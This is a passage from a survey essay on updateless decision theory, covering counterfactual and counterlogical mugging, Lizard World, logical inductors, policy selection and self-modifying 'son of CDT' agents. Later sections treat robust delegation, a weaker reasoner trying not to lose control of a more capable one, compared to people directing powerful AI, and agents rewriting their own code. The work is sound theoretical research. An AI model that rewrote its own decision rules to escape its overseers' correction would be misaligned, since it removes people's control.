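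Wei Dai objected in the comments that this problem isn't specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then never eat one. Dai asked why a reasonable prior, which presumably gives such gods very little probability, wouldn't solve both problems.

Demski answered that an updateless agent has Dai's problem and the lizards as well, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. He listed three things that help an updateful agent with the apple god:

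- Evidence can count against the god, if that hypothesis predicts badly.
- A prior that favours simple hypotheses will penalize a god who needs a long description, or else give it sensible predictions that evidence can test.
- People can correct the agent directly, by telling it that it has overestimated the value of leaving apples alone.

None of this does much to reduce Lizard World's influence on the agent. Evidence that the agent is on Earth lowers the posterior probability of Lizard World, but an updateless agent doesn't use the posterior. Correcting the agent's estimates of value doesn't change Lizard World's prior weight.

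It is less clear whether simplicity counts against the Lizard World. The lizards can reward updateful conduct wherever it occurs, so the description of their world doesn't have to specify Earth, which would make it long. Demski grants that if the agent's utilities are bounded, spreading the reward over so many worlds leaves little to gain from updateful conduct on Earth. But the lizards might reward only agents that refuse to pay Omega in every world, in which case a single payment would forfeit the whole reward.

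Dai's example is better than this exchange suggests. A god who does nothing until you die leaves no evidence of whether he exists, so an updateful agent has to rely on its prior too. But it only has to worry about strange worlds that fit everything it has seen, while an updateless agent also has to worry about worlds that its experience contradicts. A reasonable prior for the updateless agent would have to give all of these worlds acceptable weights from the start.

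Dai doesn't think that is hopeless. He isn't sure that priors are subjective, and he sees working out what they should contain as part of philosophy. On this view, Lizard World is a reason to think harder about priors rather than to make UDT learn.

### The same coin every week

Demski's other example, in which Omega visits every week about the same coin toss, doesn't depend on a strange prior. At even odds, being willing to pay in any given week has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of the $10,000 reward minus half of the $100 cost. If the agent values money linearly, each week adds the same amount, apart from any discount for later weeks. Paying only in some weeks is therefore better than never paying but worse than always paying, so the updateless agent always pays.

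As an argument against UDT, this example is weaker than Lizard World. Dai thought that paying every week was fine. Another reader saw no difference from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, which is fair, since the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already share his unease, though he hopes to make more people uneasy by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. The example is good for separating the different ways an agent might be both updateless and able to learn.

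Demski defines two. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and P₁, P₂ and so on are what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it had seen by each later step.

An agent satisfies *learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is some time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes P₀ and P₁₀₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually all be optimal under its original prior and also under the prior updated on the first hundred steps. That is possible only if the same acts are eventually optimal under both.

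When Omega visits weekly, P₀ recommends paying every week and P₁, which includes the result of the toss, recommends refusing every week, so no behaviour can satisfy both. An agent can therefore achieve learning-UDT only if its prior excludes such arrangements or gives them too little weight to matter. Narrowing the prior this way gives up some of the breadth that made it attractive, and the agent is back in Alice's position if one of the excluded worlds turns out to be real.

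*Eventual learning* changes the agent instead of the prior. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the prior P_f(t), where f is a function that never decreases and grows without limit. The agent can lag behind its evidence, but every piece of evidence gets into its prior sooner or later. Suppose it always uses the beliefs it had ten weeks ago:

| Agent | One toss, used every week | A fresh toss every week |
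|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Never pays | Never pays |
| Updateless from P₀ | Pays whenever asked | Pays whenever asked |
| Eventual learner with a ten-week lag | Pays ten times, then stops | Pays whenever asked |

The eventual learner does well with fresh coins because it can learn from Omega's long record of honesty without updating on this week's toss. After ten weeks it has also learned that it lives on Earth, so the lizards no longer influence its decisions. But the definition doesn't specify the lag. It allows ten weeks, ten centuries or no lag, and an agent with no lag is updateful.

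The eventual learner is also inconsistent over time. Under P₀, stopping after ten weeks loses $4,950 of expected value in each later week (before discounting), so the agent at time 0 would pay a good deal to prevent its later self from learning. Demski uses eventual learning to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn at all, but he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

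### A critic's dilemma

The essay ends with a dialogue in which an imagined critic attacks both proposals. The critic argues that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. If the agent's prior instead excludes lasting ties between branches, someone has to explain why no such ties exist in reality, or else the agent is deluded. The critic adds that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, so Demski wants it to ignore good reasons.

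Demski concedes for the sake of argument that Lizard World is possible. He compares excluding it from the prior to an assumption in learning theory. An agent can't explore freely if a wrong move might ruin it forever, so theorists often assume that the world contains no such traps, knowing that this isn't strictly true. Demski also suspects that a limited agent can believe in only so many ties between branches at once, which might keep their number down without any special assumption.

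He replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent wouldn't rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues have since proved that an agent that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if the world rewards it only for what it does and not for how it makes its decisions. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance has no later decisions left to trust or distrust.

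The theorem is of limited use for the critic. The lizards reward a policy regardless of how the agent arrived at it, so the theorem also covers the agent that refuses Omega for their sake, and that agent has no wish to change either. An agent's contentment with its own rule is therefore poor evidence that it started from a sensible prior. Demski replies similarly to the critic about good reasons, saying that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior is good. He argues more broadly that people are still finding out which prior they endorse.

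### A prior as a bargain between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent might settle conflicts between branches by bargaining. The agent would treat each hypothesis in the prior as a party that cares only about what happens if that hypothesis is true, and follow whatever policy the parties would agree on. If no other policy would help one party without hurting another, some fixed set of weights on the hypotheses would justify the same policy, so the agent still has something that works like a prior. But the bargain determines the weights, so the two outcomes of a fair coin need not be weighted equally.

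Demski gives a small calculation. The agent has $500, and Omega will make five offers based on the same toss. Each acceptance costs $100 in the branch where Omega asks for money and brings in $10,000 in the other branch. Nash bargaining, a standard solution from game theory, chooses the deal that maximizes the product of what the parties gain compared with having no deal. If having no deal is worth $0 to both branches, that is the product of their final wealth:

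| Offers accepted | Wealth in the branch that gains | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

An ordinary updateless agent decides by the last column and accepts all five offers, while the bargaining agent accepts two. To stop there, an expected-value maximizer would have to be indifferent to each further offer, which requires a probability of 100/101 for the branch where accepting is a loss. The bargain therefore treats a fair coin as if it were about 99% likely to have landed on that side.

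Raising the reward doesn't change the answer. Even if Omega offered a million dollars each time, two acceptances would still beat three, because the product rule never makes the paying branch give up more than half its money. This makes the idea promising for Lizard World, where the trouble comes from hypotheses under which the agent gets enormous rewards, but only if it obeys everywhere. Demski wonders whether a fair bargain could let the agent dismiss such hypotheses as greedy, but leaves the question open.

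The answer depends heavily on starting from $0. Without a deal, each branch would keep its $500, and if the calculation starts from there, the paying branch loses whenever a mugging is accepted, so it agrees to none. Demski recognizes that a branch that only pays has no motive to bargain, so he has to suppose that the muggings are part of some larger agreement from which it also benefits. He calls the analysis hand-wavy. Nobody has said what the larger agreement would contain or who decides what counts as having no deal, and those choices would determine much of what the prior determined before.

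### Soto's reply

Martín Soto was unconvinced by any attempt to have both learning and commitment. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he had already doubted that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness exists, or that very intelligent systems would automatically adopt it. His *Brain-dump on Updatelessness and real agents* argues that the only way to be sure your later self will be just like you is to decide by your current prior and keep that prior forever.

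In the comments on the essay, Soto argued that an agent either updates, and exposes itself to anyone who can exploit what it learns, or doesn't update, and stays stuck with its first guess. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar offers can accept some of them and get part of the benefit of commitment without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto replied that in each single decision the agent still either uses the new information or doesn't, and that spreading its choices over many offers doesn't reduce that conflict.

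Demski thought the two positions were compatible, and they are. He was describing a pattern of choices that might limit the damage from a bad prior, while Soto was denying that any pattern avoids it entirely. In practice, they disagree about what to study next. Soto thinks no general rule can tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, so researchers should look at the particular priors people have and the world they live in. Demski wants to keep working on general rules under simplifying assumptions and make those assumptions more realistic over time.

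### When an updateless agent learns anyway

Demski and colleagues (2025) describe a variant of the mugging that shows when an updateless agent responds to evidence without changing its rule. The possible reward is $100, and Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely before the agent sees some practice tosses. Suppose these tosses suggest a 95% chance of heads.

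If Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead bases the reward on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, willingness to pay after this run also helps when the practice tosses came out differently. Averaged over every bias, the coin lands tails half the time, so willingness has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = $40.50 for each time such a run occurs. The agent therefore pays, and would have paid whatever the practice tosses showed.

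When an updateless agent's act barely affects other branches, as in an ordinary bet, the agent acts as if it had updated. Whether it can learn from a broad prior therefore depends on how many worlds in that prior link its acts to payoffs in other branches, and how strongly.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of LessWrong posts planned in ten parts, is the most sustained attempt to measure this. It starts by observing that no agent can do well in every conceivable world, because for any policy there is a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes any deviation. Even an agent that makes ten decisions, with two possible observations and two possible acts each time, has 1,023 situations to plan for. It therefore has 2^1023 policies, a number with more than 300 digits, and there are at least as many such worlds. Diffractor concludes that progress requires restricting which worlds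 the prior includes, and that any prior with good learning properties implicitly does so.

The proposed restriction is that an act in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does elsewhere. This amount is the influence of situation s on situation b, written m_b(s). If m_b(s) is 0.03, switching the act at s changes the probability of what the agent observes at b by three percentage points.

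These influences can't all be large. If each of a thousand acts could raise the probability of some observation by a half, an agent that chose them all would push it far above 1, which is impossible. The influences on any one observation must therefore add up to at most 1, so a world can depend heavily on a few of the agent's acts or very slightly on many of them.

Diffractor compares the influence m_b(s) with μ(s), the prior probability of reaching s, to see whether an old commitment will govern a decision. If μ(s) is much larger, what happens in the agent's own situation matters more, and it acts much as an updateful agent would. If the influence is larger, the agent defers to its past self. An agent outgrows its early commitments if the ratio m_b(s)/μ(s), averaged over the situations it passes through, shrinks towards zero for every b. The restriction comes close to ensuring this because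 it bounds the expected total of the ratios. The agent reaches s with probability μ(s), so that total is the sum of μ(s) × m_b(s)/μ(s), which equals the sum of the influences and is therefore at most 1.

But that expectation is calculated from the prior. Diffractor points out that the agent may go on deferring to its past self forever in a history that the prior considered very improbable. An agent on Earth that began almost certain of Lizard World would be in such a history. The restriction also excludes by assumption the lizards who reward only perfect obedience, because each of the agent's acts matters to them only if all its other acts comply. It still allows the weekly mugging, where each payment affects only the same week's reward in the other branch. No single moment has much influence over the agent's life, but the agent still pays every week.

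The fourth part of *UDT1.01* proposes whose beliefs should count. The agent uses its present beliefs for an act's effects on the future, and the beliefs of the affected past self for effects on its own past. It uses the beliefs of the latest self who didn't yet know which branch would be real for effects on other branches. With Omega's coin, that self is the agent just before it heard the result, with everything it had learned up to then. Its prior is much better informed than the one the agent started with, and would usually give the coin the odds that the evidence supports.

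In Lizard World, the latest self that didn't know which world was real may be the very first one, so choosing the latest uninformed self doesn't avoid the first self's ignorance. The agent has to rely instead on a limited budget for considerations like these. Diffractor expects ordinary effects to settle most decisions if the agent thinks such cases are rare. Diffractor also lets a large enough surprise override an old promise, so a promise made when a single life was at stake might give way when the whole world is. The argument that this rule is the best available needs assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong. One of the hardest parts is that the agent has to work out its beliefs about influence by thinking, which takes time and changes those beliefs.

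## A digit of pi: how long to think before committing

Diffractor's agent thinks to find out how much influence it has, and this thinking changes its beliefs much as looking at a coin does. Nesov had already described the simplest case of this. His follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even (heads), Omega asks for $100, and if it is odd (tails), the reward is $10,000. Later writers call this counterlogical mugging.

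The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money. An agent that has never calculated the digit can reasonably think odd and even equally likely, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950, just as with a coin. An agent that has calculated the digit knows it had to be 8. If it pays, it gives up $100 for the sake of an impossible world.

The even odds must also account for how Omega picked the digit. One reader objected that Omega could look up the digits beforehand and choose one that lets it collect. The reply was that Omega isn't trying to win, which is true in the story, but an agent couldn't be sure of it. This doubt hardly matters at these stakes, because the agent should refuse only if it is more than about 98% sure that Omega chose the digit to take its money.

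### Why a perfect Bayesian cannot be unsure of a digit

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you know but that you haven't worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the example of a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because you didn't see the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss whose result you can't work out by thinking. Or you might know the input and still be unsure, because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which you could work out by thinking alone but haven't had time to.

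Standard probability theory only allows uncertainty about things like the coin. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, A implies B if B is true whenever A is. "The 10,000th digit of pi is 8" is true whenever "1 + 1 = 2" is, because neither could be false. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is 8 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Choosing a different prior won't help, because every coherent prior assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit. An updateless agent with such a prior would refuse to pay Omega, since even at time 0 it would be certain that the digit is 8. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice all assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent facing a decision can perform every relevant computation.

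I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Several people have since proposed suspending the law until the agent has proved that A implies B. The agent can then give an even digit a probability of one half, but the proposal also allows any other probability and doesn't determine which one a sensible reasoner would have in the meantime.

### How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues' partial solution is the logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it computes. It works like a stock market. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

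The algorithm goes through the same steps each day:

1. A slow theorem-prover adds a few more proved statements to its list, which fixes what some of the shares are worth.
2. A growing collection of traders, each of them a program with a limited budget, submits rules for what to buy and sell at which prices.
3. The algorithm searches for prices at which the traders as a group could make almost no profit that day, however the open statements turn out. It publishes those prices as the day's probabilities.

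Suppose the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for digits too distant for anyone to calculate. A trader can exploit this without knowing any digits by buying all the shares. About one in ten will eventually be worth a dollar, so the trader makes an average of 5 cents per share and can keep doing so forever. The algorithm prevents this by raising the price to about 10 cents. For the same reason, it prices "this digit is even" at about 50 cents. Once some traders have had time to calculate a particular digit, they buy or sell shares in it until the price is close to a dollar or to zero.

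The formal requirement is that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from this condition. For example, the prices reflect patterns among mathematical statements well before the theorem-prover can confirm them. They acknowledge that the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't choose what to think about. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so the prices at any given early stage may be very poor.

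The logical inductor gives an updateless agent a state of belief where the digit is still at 50%, which a Bayesian prior could not. But it gives a state of belief for each day of thinking, and any of them could serve as the agent's time 0.

### A weak agent that builds a strong one

One option is to choose the earliest state and never leave it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), a LessWrong post, explains why someone might feel driven to this. Suppose you are writing an AI system and currently give even odds to the parity of the millionth digit of pi. You want the system to pay Omega, even if it has a proof of the digit by the time Omega asks. To the system, though, this may look like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4. If it is willing to bet on digits as it would on coins, consistency over time seems to require a "logical prior" that it never revises.

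*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) restates the problem with two agents. A "stupid" agent can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. But if the stupid agent writes the smart one, it will write one that pays. The notes suggest that the smart agent should inherit its logical prior from its makers and keep treating as uncertain whatever they couldn't calculate.

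Taken literally, this would make the smart agent foolish about ordinary bets. If someone offered it a dollar for naming the parity of the digit, it would guess and win half the time, although it could easily have calculated the digit. To fix this, the agent can use its prior to choose a program instead of an act. If the prior gives even odds on the parity, the program "guess" earns 50 cents on average, while "calculate the digit, then answer" earns a dollar for certain. In the mugging, the best program is still one that pays regardless of what the calculation shows. The agent can therefore use its calculations without letting them change its view of which program was best.

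The notes then describe how to build a prior of this kind by assigning weights to a collection of mathematical theories. Some of these are inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic together with a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. The method gives the right answers "given a suitable prior", so somebody still has to choose the weights.

### Policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor to provide the prior. The agent will eventually run the inductor to some stage n, but it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, f(n). One possible choice is f(n) = log n. Write P_n for the prices at stage n. The agent then proceeds as follows:

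1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n).
2. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the later prices P_n as its input and produces an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and selects the one with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, feeds P_n to the selected policy and does what the policy prescribes.

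In symbols,

best = argmax over p of E_f(n)(U | policy = p), and act = best(P_n),

where U is the agent's utility and E_f(n) is the expected value according to the prices at stage f(n).

Three details make this workable. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, so that the inductor gets evidence about policies the agent would otherwise never try. The set of policies has to grow slowly as n increases, because the top-rated policy in a large set is likely to be one whose rating from early prices is too high. Finally, n may have so many digits that no statement about it has a price yet at stage f(n), so the agent rates each policy on an unspecified problem of the same kind and lets the policy respond to the details of the real one.

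In counterlogical mugging, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). At that point the digit is still at even odds, so a policy of paying has the higher expected value. If the agent already knows by then that the digit is even, it selects a policy of refusing. As an illustration, let n be a million and suppose that Omega uses digits that take the inductor 10, 500 or 100,000 stages to work out. All of them are even, so Omega asks for money each time:

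| Choice of f(n) | Stage at which the agent commits | 10-stage digit | 500-stage digit | 100,000-stage digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| √n | 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| n (fully updateful) | 1,000,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more cases but commits from cruder beliefs. At stage 20, the traders have had little time to correct bad prices, and the agent may give real weight to possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. Demski thinks an agent that wants to pay Omega for fairly easy digits has to take some of these crazier possibilities seriously too. He is more troubled by the theory's lack of guidance on choosing f. He calls the whole method a "dirty trick", but says it solves more problems than any other he knew of.

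Nobody has to write down the agent's prior anymore, because the inductor produces one at every stage. But somebody still has to choose how long the inductor runs before the agent commits, and for a 500-stage digit that choice determines whether the agent pays. Eventual learning left a similar function unspecified.

Two of Demski's other examples show why a single f is unlikely to suit every problem. In the first, called Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor puts money in a box if it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box and leave a smaller prize beside it. The predictor can run the inductor only to stage g(n), which is earlier than n. By stage n, the agent can see exactly what the predictor did, and taking both prizes then looks better whatever is in the box. But a predictor that has learned to expect this leaves the box empty. The agent does well only if f(n) is small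 enough compared with g(n) for the predictor to reproduce its choice of policy, so how long the agent can think before committing depends on how long the predictor thinks.

This case is better for the agent than the mugging. As a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) points out, an agent that pays Omega still exists afterwards but is poorer. An agent facing the predictor can prevent its present situation from arising, so if it reliably takes one box, it needn't expect to find that box empty.

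In the other example, someone builds an agent to plant flowers, reads its code and switches it on only if it will plant them. The agent finds planting a nuisance, but would rather plant flowers than never exist. To see planting as worthwhile, it has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. It may be unable to do this if its earliest information includes sense data or facts about itself. Even if it can, an agent that doesn't yet know whether it exists is in a poor position to make lasting decisions about anything else.

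### Attempts to choose f

Readers of Demski's post suggested ways round the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that the agent uses its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use those at stage f(n), and uses those to decide how to use P_n. With a million stages and base-2 logarithms, the agent would use its stage-4 beliefs to decide how to use its stage-20 beliefs.

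Soto replied to Ngo that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but the very early reasoner at the top makes sillier decisions. They also leave open how fast f should grow. He argued that this question has no general answer, because to know which information you should have ignored, you must either have already thought about it, and so updated on it, or have started with the right prior by luck.

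That seems right as an argument against a rule that works from every starting point, but it leaves open whether some f works well in the actual world. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because an agent that updates too little might give control to beings that we don't think exist, and one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate. The post concludes that it would be surprising if there were a principled sweet spot for f, but also surprising if nothing formal could be said about where it lies.

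Policy selection also fails the *Troll Bridge* problem for any f that keeps growing. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as a random experiment or a flaw in its logic. The agent eventually finds a circular-looking but valid proof that crossing would mean an explosion, so it refuses to cross even though crossing would have been safe. Paul Christiano doubted that the proof worked for policy selection, and Demski agreed that it needed more thorough checking.

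### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

In policy selection, the reasoner at stage f(n) chooses a program for the much more capable reasoner at stage n. Garrabrant thinks this is why mathematical uncertainty is so much harder for an updateless agent than uncertainty about coins. His *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) starts from the standard models, in which the agent can already do all the mathematics it will ever need and later only makes observations. It can write down an act for every possible observation at the beginning of time, so its later selves only have to look up the answer.

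If the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are smarter than the one that chooses the policy. The early agent can't list every calculation its later selves might do and decide how to react to each result. It has to pick a complicated program and run it without fully understanding what it will do. Garrabrant calls this robust delegation, meaning that a limited agent directs a more powerful one and tries not to lose control of it. People trying to direct a powerful AI system have the same problem.

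In Diffractor's example, ten yes-or-no observations gave the agent about a thousand situations to plan for. If it also plans for the results of twenty yes-or-no calculations, it has about a billion. Finding the best plan would require more calculations, and the plan contains no instructions for reacting to their results.

The early reasoner has two simple options. It could tell its successor to do whatever looks best at stage n, but then it has committed to nothing and its successor will refuse to pay Omega. Or it could order a fixed act, but then its successor can't use anything it learns. For anything in between, the early reasoner has to specify which of its successor's conclusions should count, in terms that it understands at stage f(n). It is easy to write "Pay Omega even if you can calculate the digit", but far harder to write an instruction that covers every bargain resembling Omega's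 and no others.

Demski and colleagues agree that nobody can build a powerful agent by having it choose all its responses in one enormous computation. They adopt what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that a theory of trust between agents must allow for a first agent that can't predict what the second will do and has to rely on the second's general properties, such as how it makes decisions. Policy selection doesn't fully follow this principle, because the early reasoner rates programs by the results it predicts from its crude prices, and the agent is then locked into the highest-rated one.

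### What would have happened if the digit were odd

Omega can decide whether to pay an agent after tails by running the agent's program with "heads" as the input. It is less clear how Omega could find out what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, because an agent that calculates the digit will always get the same answer.

In Nesov's solution, Omega finds the part of the agent's program that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its output with the opposite answer and runs the altered program. One commenter asked whether Omega could also ask what the agent would do if 0 were odd, and concluded that such questions have no objective answer because the result depends on the details of Omega's program. The reply was that a distant digit of pi is easier to isolate than the evenness of a small number, because so little else in the agent's mind depends on the digit.

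The commenter also pointed out a version that avoids the difficulty. If Omega only considers what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, there is an objective answer, because Omega can run the unaltered program with that message as input. The digit then works like a coin, since the agent has to decide how to respond to a message and needn't imagine a world with different mathematics.

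*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, develops the objection into a case against caring about impossible worlds at all. It uses universal inductors, which are logical inductors that learn by conditioning on mathematical statements, as a Bayesian conditions on evidence, rather than by receiving theorems from a theorem-prover. An earlier post, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, tried to build an updateless agent from them. The attempt failed because it did not distinguish uncertainty about which theory is true from uncertainty about what a calculation will give.

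In the new argument, Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit comes out one way and asks for $1 if it comes out the other way. A universal inductor that has seen enough earlier digits becomes almost certain of the distant one. If the digit is the one for which Omega pays, being willing to pay the $1 is worth about $2 to the agent, so it is willing. If the digit is the other one, being willing is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses.

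The post argues that a universal inductor is very hard to fool, in reply to the objection that an agent couldn't tell it was in an impossible world because its calculation would change along with the digit. The inductor's traders calculate the digit by every efficient method, including methods nobody has invented yet, encrypted methods and programs that check themselves for tampering. To change the digit consistently for all of them, Omega would have to change whatever their methods depend on, and then whatever that depends on, until it had changed all of mathematics.

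If Omega altered only the calculations it found, its payments would depend on how the agent calculates the digit. Two agents could know the same digit and act identically in the real world, yet earn different amounts. One calculates the digit in obscure ways that Omega's surgery misses, so in the simulation it still knows the true digit, agrees to pay and earns the reward. The other calculates openly, so it believes the altered digit, refuses to pay and earns nothing. The post calls this test unfair, and the theorem by Demski and colleagues also excludes such worlds.

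*Doubts about Updatelessness* then proposes a rule for how much to learn before choosing a policy. Suppose Omega uses a random bit, paying $2 on a 1 and asking for $1 on a 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. If the agent doesn't look, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks, it can choose to be willing only when the second bit is a 1. That is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 half the time and nothing otherwise, or about $0.63 on average.

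Looking helps only if Omega holds the second bit fixed when it imagines its own bit coming out differently. If Omega would change both bits, the agent does better by choosing its policy before looking. The general rule is to update on everything the predictor holds fixed and then choose a policy. On this view, the agent is trying to influence the predictor's computation and doesn't need to care about worlds where pi has different digits.

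This is the most promising suggestion so far about when to stop thinking, because it gives a reason to ignore some facts and learn others. It is harder to apply to pi, because the agent would have to know whether Omega holds fixed the formula for pi, the neighbouring digits or the agent's memory of having done the calculation. Finding out how Omega's simulation works also takes thought, and the agent may stumble on the digit while doing so. The post's proof uses ordinary probabilities and doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors. Its argument from universal inductors concerns an agent that can predict the digit before it picks a policy. An agent that can't do so at stage f(n) still has to choose between paying and refusing at even odds.

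### Updating on calculations only

A simpler proposal is to make the agent updateless about what it observes and updateful about what it calculates. It would pay Omega after a coin toss but not after calculating an even digit. Nobody would have to choose an f, because more thinking would always be better.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy works on, may already provide a precise theory for the half of the proposal that deals with observations. In it, an agent reasons with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. In an earlier interview on AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that it solves counterfactual mugging and the other problems that led people to invent updateless decision theory, which they never fully formalised. For the other half, the agent could treat the results of its own calculations as a second stream of evidence and update on them in the ordinary way.

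A LessWrong commenter defended the compromise in a discussion with Soto, mainly because it never gives an agent a motive to avoid clear thinking. No agent would need to stop thinking about a rival for fear of losing to it. The compromise also allows cooperation in the kinds of prediction problem common in the real world. However, the agent does badly in a world full of counterlogical muggings. The commenter saw no reason to expect such a world, and thought that an agent that found itself in one could protect itself with outside commitments, for example by building another agent that pays.

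Soto first replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a clean division between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter couldn't see the problem, arguing that if an agent has a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which observations arrive, whatever it works out internally is a calculation.

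That definition is usable, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on something that seems irrelevant. An agent that works out in its head that the digit is 8 has made a calculation and refuses to pay, while one that reads the 8 from a calculator has made an observation and pays, unless it later checks the digit for itself. A comment on the 2012 post about logical probabilities gives a similar example, in which a safe contains some ordinary fact and the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not having solved the problem. Soto was willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that all advanced agents would distinguish calculations from observations in the same way.

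Soto's second reply is that some agents might still gain by committing before they calculate, even if every agent could tell calculations from observations. He says he would update on all his calculations if he were sure that everyone else would do the same. He doubts that they would, because different agents may start from different priors and commit early. He also expects that situations with the structure of counterlogical mugging could be common in bargaining between agents, even if Omega never appears.

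If so, the agent may need the outside commitments that the commenter kept in reserve. Soto answered that an agent has to make these commitments before it has thought much, so they may be bad. If it finishes its calculations first, it will already know the digit and no longer see a reason to build something that pays.

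## An agent that reflects on which prior to use

An agent that uses an external mechanism to bind itself, or rewrites its own code, does so at a particular moment and relies on the beliefs it has then. So one answer is that an agent commits from whatever it believed when it made itself updateless. Alternatively, the agent could work out which prior it endorses and use that one, regardless of when it commits.

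### What a self-modifying agent turns into

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask whether programmers could leave the choice of decision theory to the machine, since an intelligent system should notice and correct its own mistakes. Their test case is a causal decision theorist that will soon play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

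Once the copy exists, the agent reasons that its own move can't affect the copy's, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, and both get 1. But if the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy inherits the change and both get 2. So an agent that judges acts by their effects wants to stop judging them that way, if it can make the change before the copying.

Decision theorists call the result "son of CDT" (CDT stands for causal decision theory), and they call its evidential counterpart "son of EDT". When the agent rewrites itself at time t, it instructs all its later selves to do whatever works best according to its picture of causes and effects at t. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the moment when the parent wrote its code has "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents that son of CDT builds later will care about the same moment. When son of CDT faces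 the predictor that fills a box for agents who leave the smaller prize, it leaves that prize if the predictor examined son of CDT itself, but takes both prizes if the predictor examined the parent.

In Omega's game, its choice therefore depends on what the agent knew at t and on whether Omega had already examined it:

| When the agent rewrote itself | Omega examines it afterwards | Omega had already examined it |
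|---|---|---|
| It didn't know how the coin landed | Pays after heads | Refuses |
| It knew that the coin had landed heads | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent's prior is what it believed at t, so it refuses to pay if it already knew the result then. It also refuses if Omega examined it before t, because a causal decision theorist doesn't think that rewriting itself can change a prediction based on its old code. An evidential decision theorist might pay in that case if it didn't yet know the result, because it could treat its decision to rewrite itself as evidence of what Omega had found. But it would also keep using its beliefs from t as its prior.

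An earlier examination can be very costly. In a second example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the agent's original code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only after concluding from the code that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and still has time to rewrite itself to refuse. If the researcher can tell from the original code that the agent would do so, the researcher doesn't release the virus.

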